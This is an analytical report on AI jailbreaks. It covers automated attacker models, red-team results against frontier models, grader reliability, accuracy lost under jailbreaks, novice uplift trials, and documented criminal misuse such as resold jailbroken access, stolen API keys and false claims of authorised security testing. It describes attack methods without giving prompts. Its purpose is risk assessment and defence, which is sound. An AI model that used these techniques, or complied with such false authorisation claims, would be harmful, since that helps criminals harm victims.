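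FAR.AI left out tools that adapt to the target's responses because running them against every model and request would have cost too much. It expects such tools to do best against the models that resisted the tools it did use. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the security startup Gray Swan found in tests that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

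### Language models as attackers

Hagendorff and colleagues tested whether a language model could apply that pressure without a human's help. The four attackers, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B, were reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before replying and can therefore plan an attack out of the target's sight. The nine targets included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. For each of 70 harmful requests, the researchers gave the attacker the goal and instructions, opened the conversation with a greeting and let it run for ten turns. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 scored every reply from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. These judges were not fully independent, since Gemini 2.5 Flash was also an attacker and a target, and Grok 3 was also a target.

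The widely quoted success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests drew a top-scoring reply in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. Someone with one attacker model and one target would succeed less often, by an amount that depends on the pair. DeepSeek-R1 got a top-scoring reply to 90% of the requests from at least one of the nine targets, while Qwen3 235B did so for only 12.86%. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring reply to 90% of the requests, GPT-4o to 61.43% and Claude 4 Sonnet to 2.86% (two of the 70), counting replies to any of the four attackers. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

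Two comparisons suggest that the attackers' planning mattered. When the researchers put the 70 requests to the targets directly, the most compliant target gave a top-scoring reply to about 4% of them. When they replaced the attacker with DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before it answers, only four of 900 replies reached the top score. However, they tested only one non-reasoning model this way, and reasoning did not guarantee success. Qwen3 235B often revealed its tactics to the target, or confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

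Hagendorff and colleagues say that attackers of this kind make jailbreaking accessible to non-experts, but their attackers seemed to need more than a brief order to jailbreak the target. They needed detailed instructions, refined by the researchers through extensive testing, on how to handle refusals and which kinds of persuasion to use. The models mostly followed these instructions and added little of their own. The skill therefore still came from people, but it fitted into one block of text that works with whatever goal the user inserts. The researchers did not publish the text. Anyone who obtained it, or wrote an equivalent, could share it as easily as people shared DAN, and the recipient would not have to write any messages to the target.

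A target model's developer can defend it without seeing the attacker's instructions. In a test with DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker, the researchers appended a fixed reminder to every incoming message, telling the target to refuse firmly if the conversation had been moving towards harm. Only five of 900 messages then drew a top-scoring reply. The researchers did not measure how many legitimate conversations the reminder would disrupt.

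### Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 under automated attack

Attacker models also sometimes succeeded against much stronger models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), which the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence published in June, tested two of Anthropic's leading models on 7,826 harmful requests, from insults and bad medical advice to ransomware. The institute used HackAgent, an open-source toolkit, and ran an uncensored open-weight model on its own computers to write the prompts. The strongest attack succeeded against Opus 4.8 on more than 11% of the requests.

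A revised version, Franco (2026), *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, rechecks the results more strictly and adds a newer model, Fable 5.1. It compares four kinds of attack. Tree search develops several versions of a prompt at once and drops the weak ones. A simpler loop rewrites a prompt after each refusal. The third attack rewords the request once to make it more persuasive, and the fourth applies fixed disguises such as encoding.

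| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Rewriting after refusals | 7.66% | 4.70% | no test |
| One persuasive attempt | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | no test |

The rewriting tests covered only part of the request list, so that row is less reliable than the others.

During an attack, one model scored each reply quickly so that the search could continue. Afterwards, a panel of other models rechecked every reply that this scorer had marked as a success. In the June version, the panel had three members and a majority decided. One member confirmed 99% to 100% of the replies it read, so one more vote was almost always enough. The revision uses five judges from different companies and requires four to agree. These judges still differ a great deal, with GPT-6 Astra Pro confirming 66.5% of the replies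 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 20.0%.

Opus 4.8's failure rate varies more than sevenfold depending on how many of the five judges must agree that a reply is a failure. With the tree-search and persuasion results combined, the rate is 10.39% if one vote is enough, 5.76% if four judges must agree and 1.37% if all five must. Fable 5 has the lowest failure rate under every rule. Fable 5.1 has the highest when three or more judges must agree, and Opus 4.8 has the highest under looser rules. Franco also read a small sample of the replies that all five judges had confirmed as failures and found that the models repeatedly refused the request and then supplied the substance anyway, which would mislead anyone who checked only the opening words.

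The largest change between versions was in susceptibility to persuasion. A single attempt with a reworded request worked almost as well against Fable 5.1 as a full tree search, while Fable 5 had been nearly immune. However, Franco had switched to a newer attacker model before testing Fable 5.1, and is more confident in the direction of the change than in its size. If the weakness is real, persuading Fable 5.1 requires almost no tooling, and a novice could ask any cooperative model to reword the request.

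Fable 5 resisted tree search better than Opus 4.8 mostly because it more often gave no reply. In the combined tests, it gave no reply to 43.9% of attempts, compared with 9.0% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded at nearly the same rate against both models, 9.74% for Fable 5 and 10.13% for Opus 4.8. The distinction matters to researchers measuring how well the training works, but an attacker gets nothing from either a refusal or a missing reply.

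Franco concludes that even the best-tested models remain "reliably breakable" under sustained automated pressure. "Reliably" is hard to reconcile with a tree search that failed on more than 91% of the requests. Franco calls the attacks cheap, but dropped the rewriting tests on Fable 5.1 because they cost too much.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8, in cyber or any other domain, while the Italian institute's tools got it to give harmful answers to 11.4% of cybersecurity requests with tree search and 18.5% with rewriting. Both results can be right because the studies tested different things. FAR.AI used fixed attacks and looked for a single prompt that works on most requests in a domain. The Italian institute used tools that wrote a new attack for every request, and it counted each answer separately. A novice with such a tool no longer needs a universal jailbreak, because the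 program writes the attacks for him. Most of his questions would still go unanswered, which rules out a project that needs a hundred answers but not one that needs two.

### What counts as a success

All of these rates depend on graders, and FAR.AI checked its graders most thoroughly. Three automated evaluators scored each reply for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and a reply counted as successful only if it passed all three. Members of FAR.AI's red team then labelled 600 replies by hand and found that the evaluators had wrongly passed 2.3% of the harmless replies and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

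The second error can push a working jailbreak below the 75% threshold for counting as universal. If the evaluators miss about 24% of real successes, a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 76% and barely qualify. In biology they missed a third, so it would score about 67% and fail. The miss rate must vary between jailbreaks, since ten did qualify in biology for Grok 4.3. Still, finding no universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence that none exist than it appears. The zero counts for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are more reliable, because human reviewers found no missed successes in a random sample of 100 replies each from those models' predecessors, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

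The graders did not establish that the answers were correct. FAR.AI's labellers, who were not specialists in the harmful fields, asked whether a reply was specific and consistent enough for a specialist to assess. Hagendorff and colleagues verified some answers by hand but could not check them all or run every piece of harmful code. Skilled jailbreaks may reduce the strongest models' accuracy only slightly, as Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, but a model can give wrong answers even without a jailbreak. FAR.AI's checklists of harmful content came from the jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so a reply that repeated DeepSeek's mistakes could score well.

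## Whether a working jailbreak makes a casual user dangerous

A reply that satisfies a grader is still several steps away from causing harm. The answer has to be correct, and the user has to recognise that it is, since a jailbroken model can give a wrong answer in the same confident tone. The user then has to act on it, which may take equipment, money or practical skill. For the jailbreak to have added anything, the result also has to exceed what the user could have done without it.

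### Multiplying the steps

Take some invented figures for a person with no training who wants to do something harmful and needs one piece of advice that a model normally withholds. The model answers him 5% of the time. When it answers, it is right 70% of the time. When it is right, he recognises this half the time, and when he does, he manages to carry out the advice 10% of the time. Of the successes that remain, 60% are things he could not have done without the model. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps went well, so the chance of the whole chain is their product:

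0.05 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 ≈ 0.001

That is one in a thousand. If he copies a jailbreak from a forum and the model then answers 95% of the time, the product rises to about 0.02, or one in fifty, with the other factors unchanged.

The jailbreak makes the casual user 19 times as likely to succeed, but he still fails 98% of the time. Even a perfect jailbreak could not raise his chance of success above 2.1%, because he could still fail at the other steps. Among 1,000 people like him, there would be about 20 successes instead of one. How dangerous that is depends on the harm each success does, which could be as minor as a defaced website or as severe as an epidemic.

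A jailbreak helps some users more than others. A virologist with strong subject skill but no attack skill might recognise a correct answer 90% of the time and carry it out 60% of the time. She could also do more unaided, so suppose only 30% of her successes depend on the model. Her chance of succeeding because of the jailbreak is then about 11%, more than five times the casual user's. An average over all users would hide this difference.

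Most real projects also need more than one answer. Asking again partly makes up for the model's mistakes, but only if the user can spot a wrong answer. Otherwise, the error carries into the rest of the project. If a project needs ten correct answers and each is right 70% of the time, a user who can't tell which are right will have all ten right about 3% of the time.

### What a jailbreak does to the answer

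Some early studies counted any reply that was not a refusal as a successful jailbreak. StrongREJECT, a benchmark that Souly and colleagues published in 2024, used a language model to score how specific and convincing each reply was. Many published attacks produced replies that looked compliant but were worse than the attacked model's ordinary answers, and jailbreak techniques also lowered models' scores on standard exam questions. The benchmark's weakness was that the scoring model may not know whether dangerous instructions would work.

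Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by making models refuse questions with known answers. They took problems in mathematics and biology and instructed or trained open-weight models to decline them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded sums to be about bombs and drug deals, which set off the model's own refusals. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's normal accuracy that disappears:

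tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

The jailbreak tax is the relative drop in a model's accuracy under a jailbreak, measured only on the questions that the jailbroken model answered. A model that normally gets 80% right and 60% under a jailbreak has a jailbreak tax of 25%.

The jailbreak tax, meaning the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken, varied widely between attacks. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, normally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. An attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request removed 91% of that accuracy, leaving about 8%. Other attacks, such as showing the model many examples of an assistant complying, reduced accuracy very little. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, rewriting attacks got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by as much as 26%. A jailbreak's success rate was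 a poor guide to the quality of its output. Larger Llama models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones, so Nikolić and colleagues concluded that more capable models do not lower the tax.

A year later, Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found that they do. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and asked multiple-choice questions, mainly in biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from professional red teams or from outside testers in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, and 19 of them disguise the text with a cipher. The table gives accuracy without a jailbreak, then average accuracy across the jailbreaks.

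| Question set | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64.6% → 39.1% | 74.2% → 56.6% | 92.4% → 87.3% |
| Biosecurity knowledge (WMDP Bio) | 82.2% → 55.1% | 86.4% → 77.8% | 89.9% → 87.8% |
| Virology problems (VCT, text only) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 61.5% → 48.8% | 71.9% → 67.4% |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 53.7% → 37.5% | 62.0% → 55.0% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
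| DNA cloning plans (CloningScenarios) | 57.6% → 39.7% | 66.7% → 48.4% | 97.0% → 73.2% |

When jailbroken, Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy and Opus 4.6 lost 7.7%. Most of Opus's loss came from the cloning questions. Without them, its average loss would be about 3.5%. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 still beat an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on every question set.

The two studies probably disagree because they used different kinds of jailbreak. In the 2025 attacks that reduced performance most, a small model rewrote the question, and even a more capable target model can't recover information lost in the rewriting. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and ciphers, which keep the question intact but make it harder to read, and stronger models read ciphers better. If that is right, the jailbreak tax may still be high for automated tools that use a second model to write their attacks,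 which also require the least of the user. Neither study tested such tools on a model as capable as Opus 4.6.

A casual user would probably do somewhat worse than the table suggests. For each jailbreak, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score. They also gave the model a list of possible answers, which a person planning an attack does not have. The questions were harmless, so the researchers had to assume that jailbreaks would lower scores on harmful ones by about as much.

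Most of the 28 jailbreaks also fail against the classifiers that protect Anthropic's stronger models, so their quality hardly matters to someone whose request is blocked. Zhu and colleagues checked this with 25 harmful biology prompts. Some elaborate ciphers got past the classifier 52% to 92% of the time but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack that took months to develop, got past it 92% to 100% of the time and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2%. Anyone who received a string it produced could use nearly the model's full ability for as long as the string kept working. Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases for leading models not rely on jailbreaks making the answers much worse.

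### Novices in the laboratory and at the keyboard

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether people could use good answers. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work with the internet alone or with the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well. The participants spent 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, including growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. They had a stocked laboratory and a list of goals but no instructions. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial comes close to showing what a novice gains once a jailbreak has worked.

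The models did not help participants finish the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3% of those without AI. That difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. It estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with AI making novices somewhat less likely to succeed or more than doubling their chances. The trial was too small to narrow it further because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without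 AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that there was no benefit, although the upper end of the interval is fairly good evidence against a very large benefit.

Records of the participants' work show that the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. Participants with AI asked for their first materials sooner than those without it, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to notice a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because much of the work is easier to learn by watching. Still, the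 AI group got further at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, so a longer trial might have found a larger difference.

A real project would also be harder than the trial, in which the researchers supplied the materials and nobody had to combine the tasks into one workflow. But the models are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

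The gain was much larger on computer tasks, which don't require skilled hands. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices eight sets of problems, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Ten participants with no scientific background took the written questions, and 47 with technical training took the programming tasks. Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to more than 17% when participants also had several leading models. The paper reports this as 4.16 times more accurate, which is evidently the fourfold gain that the taxonomy of threat actors cites, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, roughly three and a half times the starting figure.

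On three of the four question sets with expert scores, novices with AI did better than the experts, who had the internet but only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Yet the novices often did worse than the models alone. On one set of molecular biology questions, the models scored 49.2% by themselves and novices using them scored 25.3%. When participants with AI said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time. These results are the best available measurement of how well users tell good answers from bad ones, and they suggest that casual users waste a lot of what the models give them.

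Unlike Hong and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues left the models' ordinary safeguards in place. Of the participants with AI, 89.6% gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards, and the researchers conclude that these barely hindered novices. They also suggest that plausible but wrong answers might deter a malicious user better than refusals, because a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. That could work on someone who can't check an answer, but it would also mislead honest students who asked similar questions.

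### Help that needs no jailbreak

A jailbreak gives no uplift if a model without safeguards would have given the same help. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measures uplift as the share of harmful tasks an attacker completes with a strong, guarded model, minus the share a weak, unguarded model completes when asked directly. If the weak model can already do 80% of the tasks, even a perfect jailbreak of the best model adds at most 20 percentage points.

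A web search or an unguarded open-weight model is enough for most existing tests that researchers use to rate jailbreaks, so a high score may represent no gain for the attacker. With only a simple jailbreak, most of the models that Brown and colleagues tried scored above 80% on the chemical, biological and cybercrime requests in HarmBench, a common test set. Tests of dangerous knowledge have a different problem, which is that models don't refuse them. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a leading set. The lack of refusals may also explain why so few of Zhang and colleagues' novices ran into difficulty. If most of their questions never triggered a safeguard, the 89.6% figure is weak evidence of how well novices get past one.

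Brown and colleagues therefore built a harder test. They had GPT-4.1 write 4,800 questions and kept those on which three strong models agreed about the answer. They then selected the 1,227 of these that safety-trained Claude models refused, and discarded any that weak open-weight models could answer. That left 50 questions in biology, about one in 25 of those refused, and some more in cybersecurity. Weak models had presumably solved many of the other refused questions, though they would have guessed some of the multiple-choice answers by luck.

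In a covert attack, the attacker splits a harmful task into innocent-looking questions for a strong model and uses a weak model to combine the replies. On the 50 biology questions, GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly when asked directly, 18.7% under the best ordinary jailbreak, and 50.6% under the covert attack. The covert attack raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 3% to 46%. The weak model alone scored close to chance, so most of the improvement came from the strong one.

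The benchmark shows that uplift is possible on hard tasks, but not how common such tasks are, because the researchers selected questions that weak models got wrong and strong ones could answer. The researchers also judged an answer correct only if strong models agreed on it. The best version of the attack involved training a model to divide up the questions, so a casual user could not easily run it unless someone packaged it.

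The covert questions were also hard to detect. Brown and colleagues scored detectors by the chance that they rank a harmful prompt above a harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A standard safety classifier scored 0.60 on the covert questions and 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks. Training it on examples raised those scores to 0.76 and 0.89. A larger model that assessed an account's most suspicious prompts together scored 0.86 on the covert questions, but it raised more false alarms when harmful prompts were a small part of the account's traffic.

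The weak model in these tests had seven billion parameters and dates from 2024. An attacker can now download a far better one. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking and related skills as closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, citing outside data, gives a lag of four to eight months for AI abilities more generally. Open models are also much cheaper to run, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

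On these figures, a jailbreak that gets hacking help from a leading closed model loses most of its usefulness after about half a year, when a free model offers similar help without one. Until then, it can be very useful, because a free model only months behind can be much less capable when the best models are improving quickly. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found it the best of its kind at offensive cyber tasks but well behind the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It couldn't complete the hardest exploits in the test, but its safeguards didn't block any of this work, so users didn't need a jailbreak to get the help it could give.

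Uplift can shrink without users becoming less dangerous. In the invented example, suppose a new open-weight model can replace the jailbroken one for most of what the casual user does, so that only 10% of his successes depend on the jailbreak instead of 60%. The jailbreak's contribution falls from about 2% to about 0.3%, but he is as likely to succeed as before. A developer that measures uplift against the latest open model could report lower uplift every year while novices became more capable.

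A company's model may also give an attacker uplift even if it is no more capable than an open model. Brown and colleagues point out that a company can run the same model much faster than an attacker can at home, and can connect it to tools and data that he doesn't have.

### When the model does the work

So far the user has had to understand an answer and carry it out. An agent, a model that can run commands, read the results and decide what to do next, can do both. This makes the most difference in hacking, where the work happens on a computer and the agent can see whether an attempt has succeeded. The casual user in the example was held back mostly by his lack of skill. If an agent raised the chance of recognising a correct answer from 50% to 90% and of carrying it out from 10% to 60%, his chance of success with the jailbreak would rise from 2% to about 22%.

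Research by RAND, an American policy institute, suggests that AI made hacking more accessible to unskilled people between 2025 and 2026. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial, commissioned by AISI to study attackers below expert level, in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. In June 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues summarised the results of RAND's earlier uplift study, evidently the same trial, in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. Participants generally struggled even with AI, the measured uplift was not statistically significant, and almost nobody succeeded at the harder challenges. But after comparing agents with humans, Sperisen and colleagues concluded that AI as of April 2026 makes offensive hacking much more widely available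 than the models of 2025 did, even to people without special expertise.

The two findings are compatible. Participants in the trial had to do much of the work themselves, and they may have limited the results, as Zhang and colleagues' novices did when they scored below the models they were using. An agent that works alone doesn't depend on a person understanding its output. However, the comparison measures what agents can do, which is an upper limit on what a novice would achieve with one. The novice still has to choose a target, set up the agent and decide what to do with whatever it obtains. If the agent has safeguards, the novice also has to keep it jailbroken for the whole task.

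That last requirement may be harder than getting a single answer. Zhu and colleagues ran nine jailbreaks on an agent doing open-ended biology research tasks, using a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training to isolate the effect on quality. The agent scored 58.6% without a jailbreak and lost an average of 40% of that with one, leaving about 35%. On single questions, the same model lost 8% to 15%. When told to use a cipher, the agent also wrote between about a quarter and nearly three quarters of its messages, depending on the cipher, in plain text that a monitor could have read. Boundary Point Jailbreaking hardly affected single answers but lowered quality much more on the agent tasks, though Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a part of the prompt that an attacker could probably improve.

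They call these results preliminary, and an earlier benchmark conflicts with them. AgentHarm, which Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2024, found that a jailbreak hardly reduced agents' ability to complete harmful tasks, but it tested only one jailbreak. Current evidence therefore doesn't settle how much of an agent's ability survives a jailbreak, and the answer probably depends on whether the model has to keep decoding the jailbreak as it works.

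The view that most jailbreaks give casual users little help is strongest for laboratory work. An agent can plan experiments and correct mistakes in a protocol, but a user without access to automated equipment still has to do the work by hand. The best support for this view is a trial of models from mid-2025. The view is much weaker for hacking. An unguarded open-weight agent can already do many of the easier hacking tasks, so a jailbreak helps a casual user most with the hard ones, which people using ordinary chat models almost always failed.

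## What developers and investigators see criminals and extremists doing

Researchers can measure how often a jailbreak works, but they need records of real misuse to learn who uses jailbreaks and what they gain. Developers hold most of those records and publish some of them. Security companies, academics and journalists add evidence from criminals' exposed files, victims' systems and interviews.

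### How investigators find misuse

A developer usually learns of misuse from its own safeguards. A classifier flags an exchange, an analyst reads more of the account's history, and the company bans the account if the user has broken its rules. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts, and the researchers included only those with enough detail to classify by hacking technique.

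This method misses any misuse that the classifier labels as ordinary use. A jailbreak that disguises a request well may also keep it out of the statistics, so the most successful attackers are probably underrepresented. Anthropic also sees only activity on its own service. If a criminal asks Claude for one part of a program and an open-weight model for the rest, Anthropic sees only the first part, and it often cannot tell whether the finished program did any damage.

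Analysts also look for links between accounts, such as shared servers, tools, aliases or targets, so that they can ban a whole group at once. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes several sets of accounts to affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to leak it unless paid. The affiliates used different tools, but Anthropic connected them by their methods and aims. Linking accounts is much harder when the attacker uses other people's accounts. One hacktivist in the report rotated through stolen API keys, which let a program use a model at the key owner's expense. The hacktivist's requests were mixed with the owners' legitimate ones. Brown and colleagues' account-level detector struggled in similar conditions.

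Developers learn of some cases from outsiders. Gambit Security, an Israeli cybersecurity firm, discovered that hackers had used Claude against Mexican government agencies, and OpenAI thanked the firm for contacting it about the same attackers. Such tips depend on someone finding evidence of AI use after an attack, but victims normally see the intrusion and not the AI conversation that helped produce it.

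Investigators also read the forums and chat channels where criminals trade. OpenAI connected one set of ChatGPT accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups partly because the users posted evidence of their work in the groups' Telegram channel. But claims on forums are hard to check. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking forum user who claimed, a day after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, to have extracted the model's hidden instructions and bypassed its restrictions on security topics. The claim could have been true, exaggerated or an advertisement. Forum monitoring, like counting public prompts, also misses attackers who keep their methods to themselves.

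The most direct outside evidence comes from prompt histories that hackers accidentally left exposed online. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Talos, the threat intelligence group of the networking company Cisco, studied these logs. They came from the coding tools Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, so they cover several companies' models, which no single developer's logs can do. The hackers were of all skill levels, mostly used closed models and got past the safeguards easily. The sample includes only people who exposed their files, and more careful attackers may use AI differently.

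### Buying access instead of finding a jailbreak

An attacker who can't get past a model's safeguards can pay somebody else to do it. *Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024) examined 212 chatbot services that criminals sold, or built on public platforms, for writing malware and scam messages. Many added a hidden jailbreak to the customer's question and forwarded both to a company's model. Others used models with few safeguards. The study found only eight language models behind the 212 services and recovered 182 prompts that the services used to get past safeguards. One service, WormGPT, took in more than $28,000 in two months.

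Those figures describe the market of 2023. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks found that two newer chatbots sold under the WormGPT name ran on Grok and on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The seller can therefore change the model while the customer keeps the same product. Sellers have also moved from chatbots to tools that automate more of the hacking. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reports Cato's account of "Trim", a Russian speaker who went from a jailbreak tutorial to selling an automated hacking tool in three months. Trim ran the tool on jailbroken Claude models, using a $4 key from the grey market.

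Many cheap keys are stolen. Legitimate customers leave keys exposed in public code, mobile apps and websites, and criminals scan for them continuously. According to Anthropic, thieves often sell the keys through brokers to fraudulent resellers, who replace each key when its allowance runs out. A stolen key also lets an attacker work at the owner's expense and makes the activity look like the owner's. The hacktivist ran a campaign on stolen keys for a month. ShinyHunters affiliates who found a victim's AI keys during a break-in used them to attack other organisations.

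Microsoft has described a similar trade in a lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139. It sued in December 2024 and two months later named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft alleges that members collected exposed customer credentials, used them to get into AI services, altered what the services would produce, and resold the access with instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. It says that creators wrote the tools, providers adapted and sold them, and users made the images. These are allegations in a civil suit, but Microsoft could draw on its own service records, and the court allowed it to seize a website central to the operation.

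The buyer of such a service doesn't need to know how to write a jailbreak, or even that one is involved. Buying access also removes much of the work of keeping an account. Someone using a stolen key doesn't have to pass an identity check, and when the developer cancels the key, the reseller supplies another. Buyers don't have to keep up with patches either, because a seller who wants to keep subscribers has a reason to replace a blocked jailbreak. A novice can therefore use the seller's skill for as long as he pays, and the price is small compared with the budget that Clymer and colleagues allow their novice.

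The buyer still needs a target and some idea of what to ask, and can't reliably check what he is buying. Anthropic describes a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers who advertised discounted access to Claude. They secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and installed software that stole the customers' own Claude credentials, which they sold to other resellers. If many sellers are like this, the market helps novices less than the number of advertisements suggests.

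### Attackers with very different skills

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes the clearest low-skill case. A criminal with only basic coding skills used Claude to build ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and sold it on internet forums for $400 to $1,200 a package. Anthropic judged that this person depended on AI to produce working malware. The buyers needed even less skill. But Anthropic is the only source for this case, and its summary does not cover how the seller got past the safeguards or what damage the buyers did.

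OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes more experienced users, whose accounts OpenAI had connected to Russian-speaking criminal groups. They were developing software for remote access, stealing passwords and avoiding detection. ChatGPT refused the openly malicious requests, so the users asked for pieces of code that were harmless separately and put them together themselves. Splitting a task needs no jailbreak text, but the user has to know which pieces to ask for and how to combine them. OpenAI could establish what the accounts requested from its own records, but those records are much weaker evidence of what the software went on to do.

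Trend Micro, a security company, documents a low-skill attacker in more detail in *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* (2026). The study describes a five-year fraud by a Russian speaker known as "bandcampro", who posed as an American patriot on Telegram, where his channel had about 17,000 subscribers. He worked mostly by hand from 2021 and began automating the operation with AI in September 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Jailbroken Gemini AI Model Supercharged Russian-Speaker's Fraud Campaign* (2026). He jailbroke Gemini by falsely claiming to be an authorised security tester, and he saved the claim in a file that the Gemini agent reloaded at the start of every session.

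With that help he got into 29 administrator accounts on websites and emptied at least one victim's cryptocurrency wallets, according to 24tv.ua's *Российский хакер взломал Google Gemini, чтобы ограбить криптокошельки*, a Ukrainian news report in Russian. He also rotated through 73 stolen keys, which reduced his running costs to almost nothing. Trend Micro's researchers called him low-skilled. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) summarises their later work, which covers more than 200 sessions in March and April 2026. By then he controlled eight computers in a dental clinic and could reach its patient database. When firewalls began blocking his control server, Gemini moved the operation to a new one in six minutes and fixed the errors without his help.

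The researchers found that Gemini had produced 89% of the text in the logs. That is a poor measure of skill, because a short order can produce pages of code, and experienced programmers who use agents also type little. Their estimates that the model did all the coding and about 90% of the troubleshooting are more informative. They also found that three text files, totalling about five kilobytes, held the jailbreak bandcampro used, a guide to the operation and instructions for rebuilding it on another server. He could have emailed them to somebody else. The recipient would still have needed a server, access to the model and a jailbreak that Google had not blocked, but hardly any of bandcampro's experience.

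The Mexican case took far more persistence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How our AI bots are ignoring their programming and giving hackers superpowers* (2026), Claude at first refused to help, and the hackers sent it more than 1,000 prompts to get past its safeguards and persuade it that they had permission to test the systems. They stole 150 gigabytes of data from government agencies. Gambit counted 195 million identities, which is more than Mexico's population, so the total must include duplicates, old records or people who have died. Gambit also reported that the hackers turned to ChatGPT for some of the work, but OpenAI said its models had refused. Anthropic confirmed it had banned the accounts involved, which supports the outline of the story but not every figure. The article does not make clear how skilled the hackers were beforehand.

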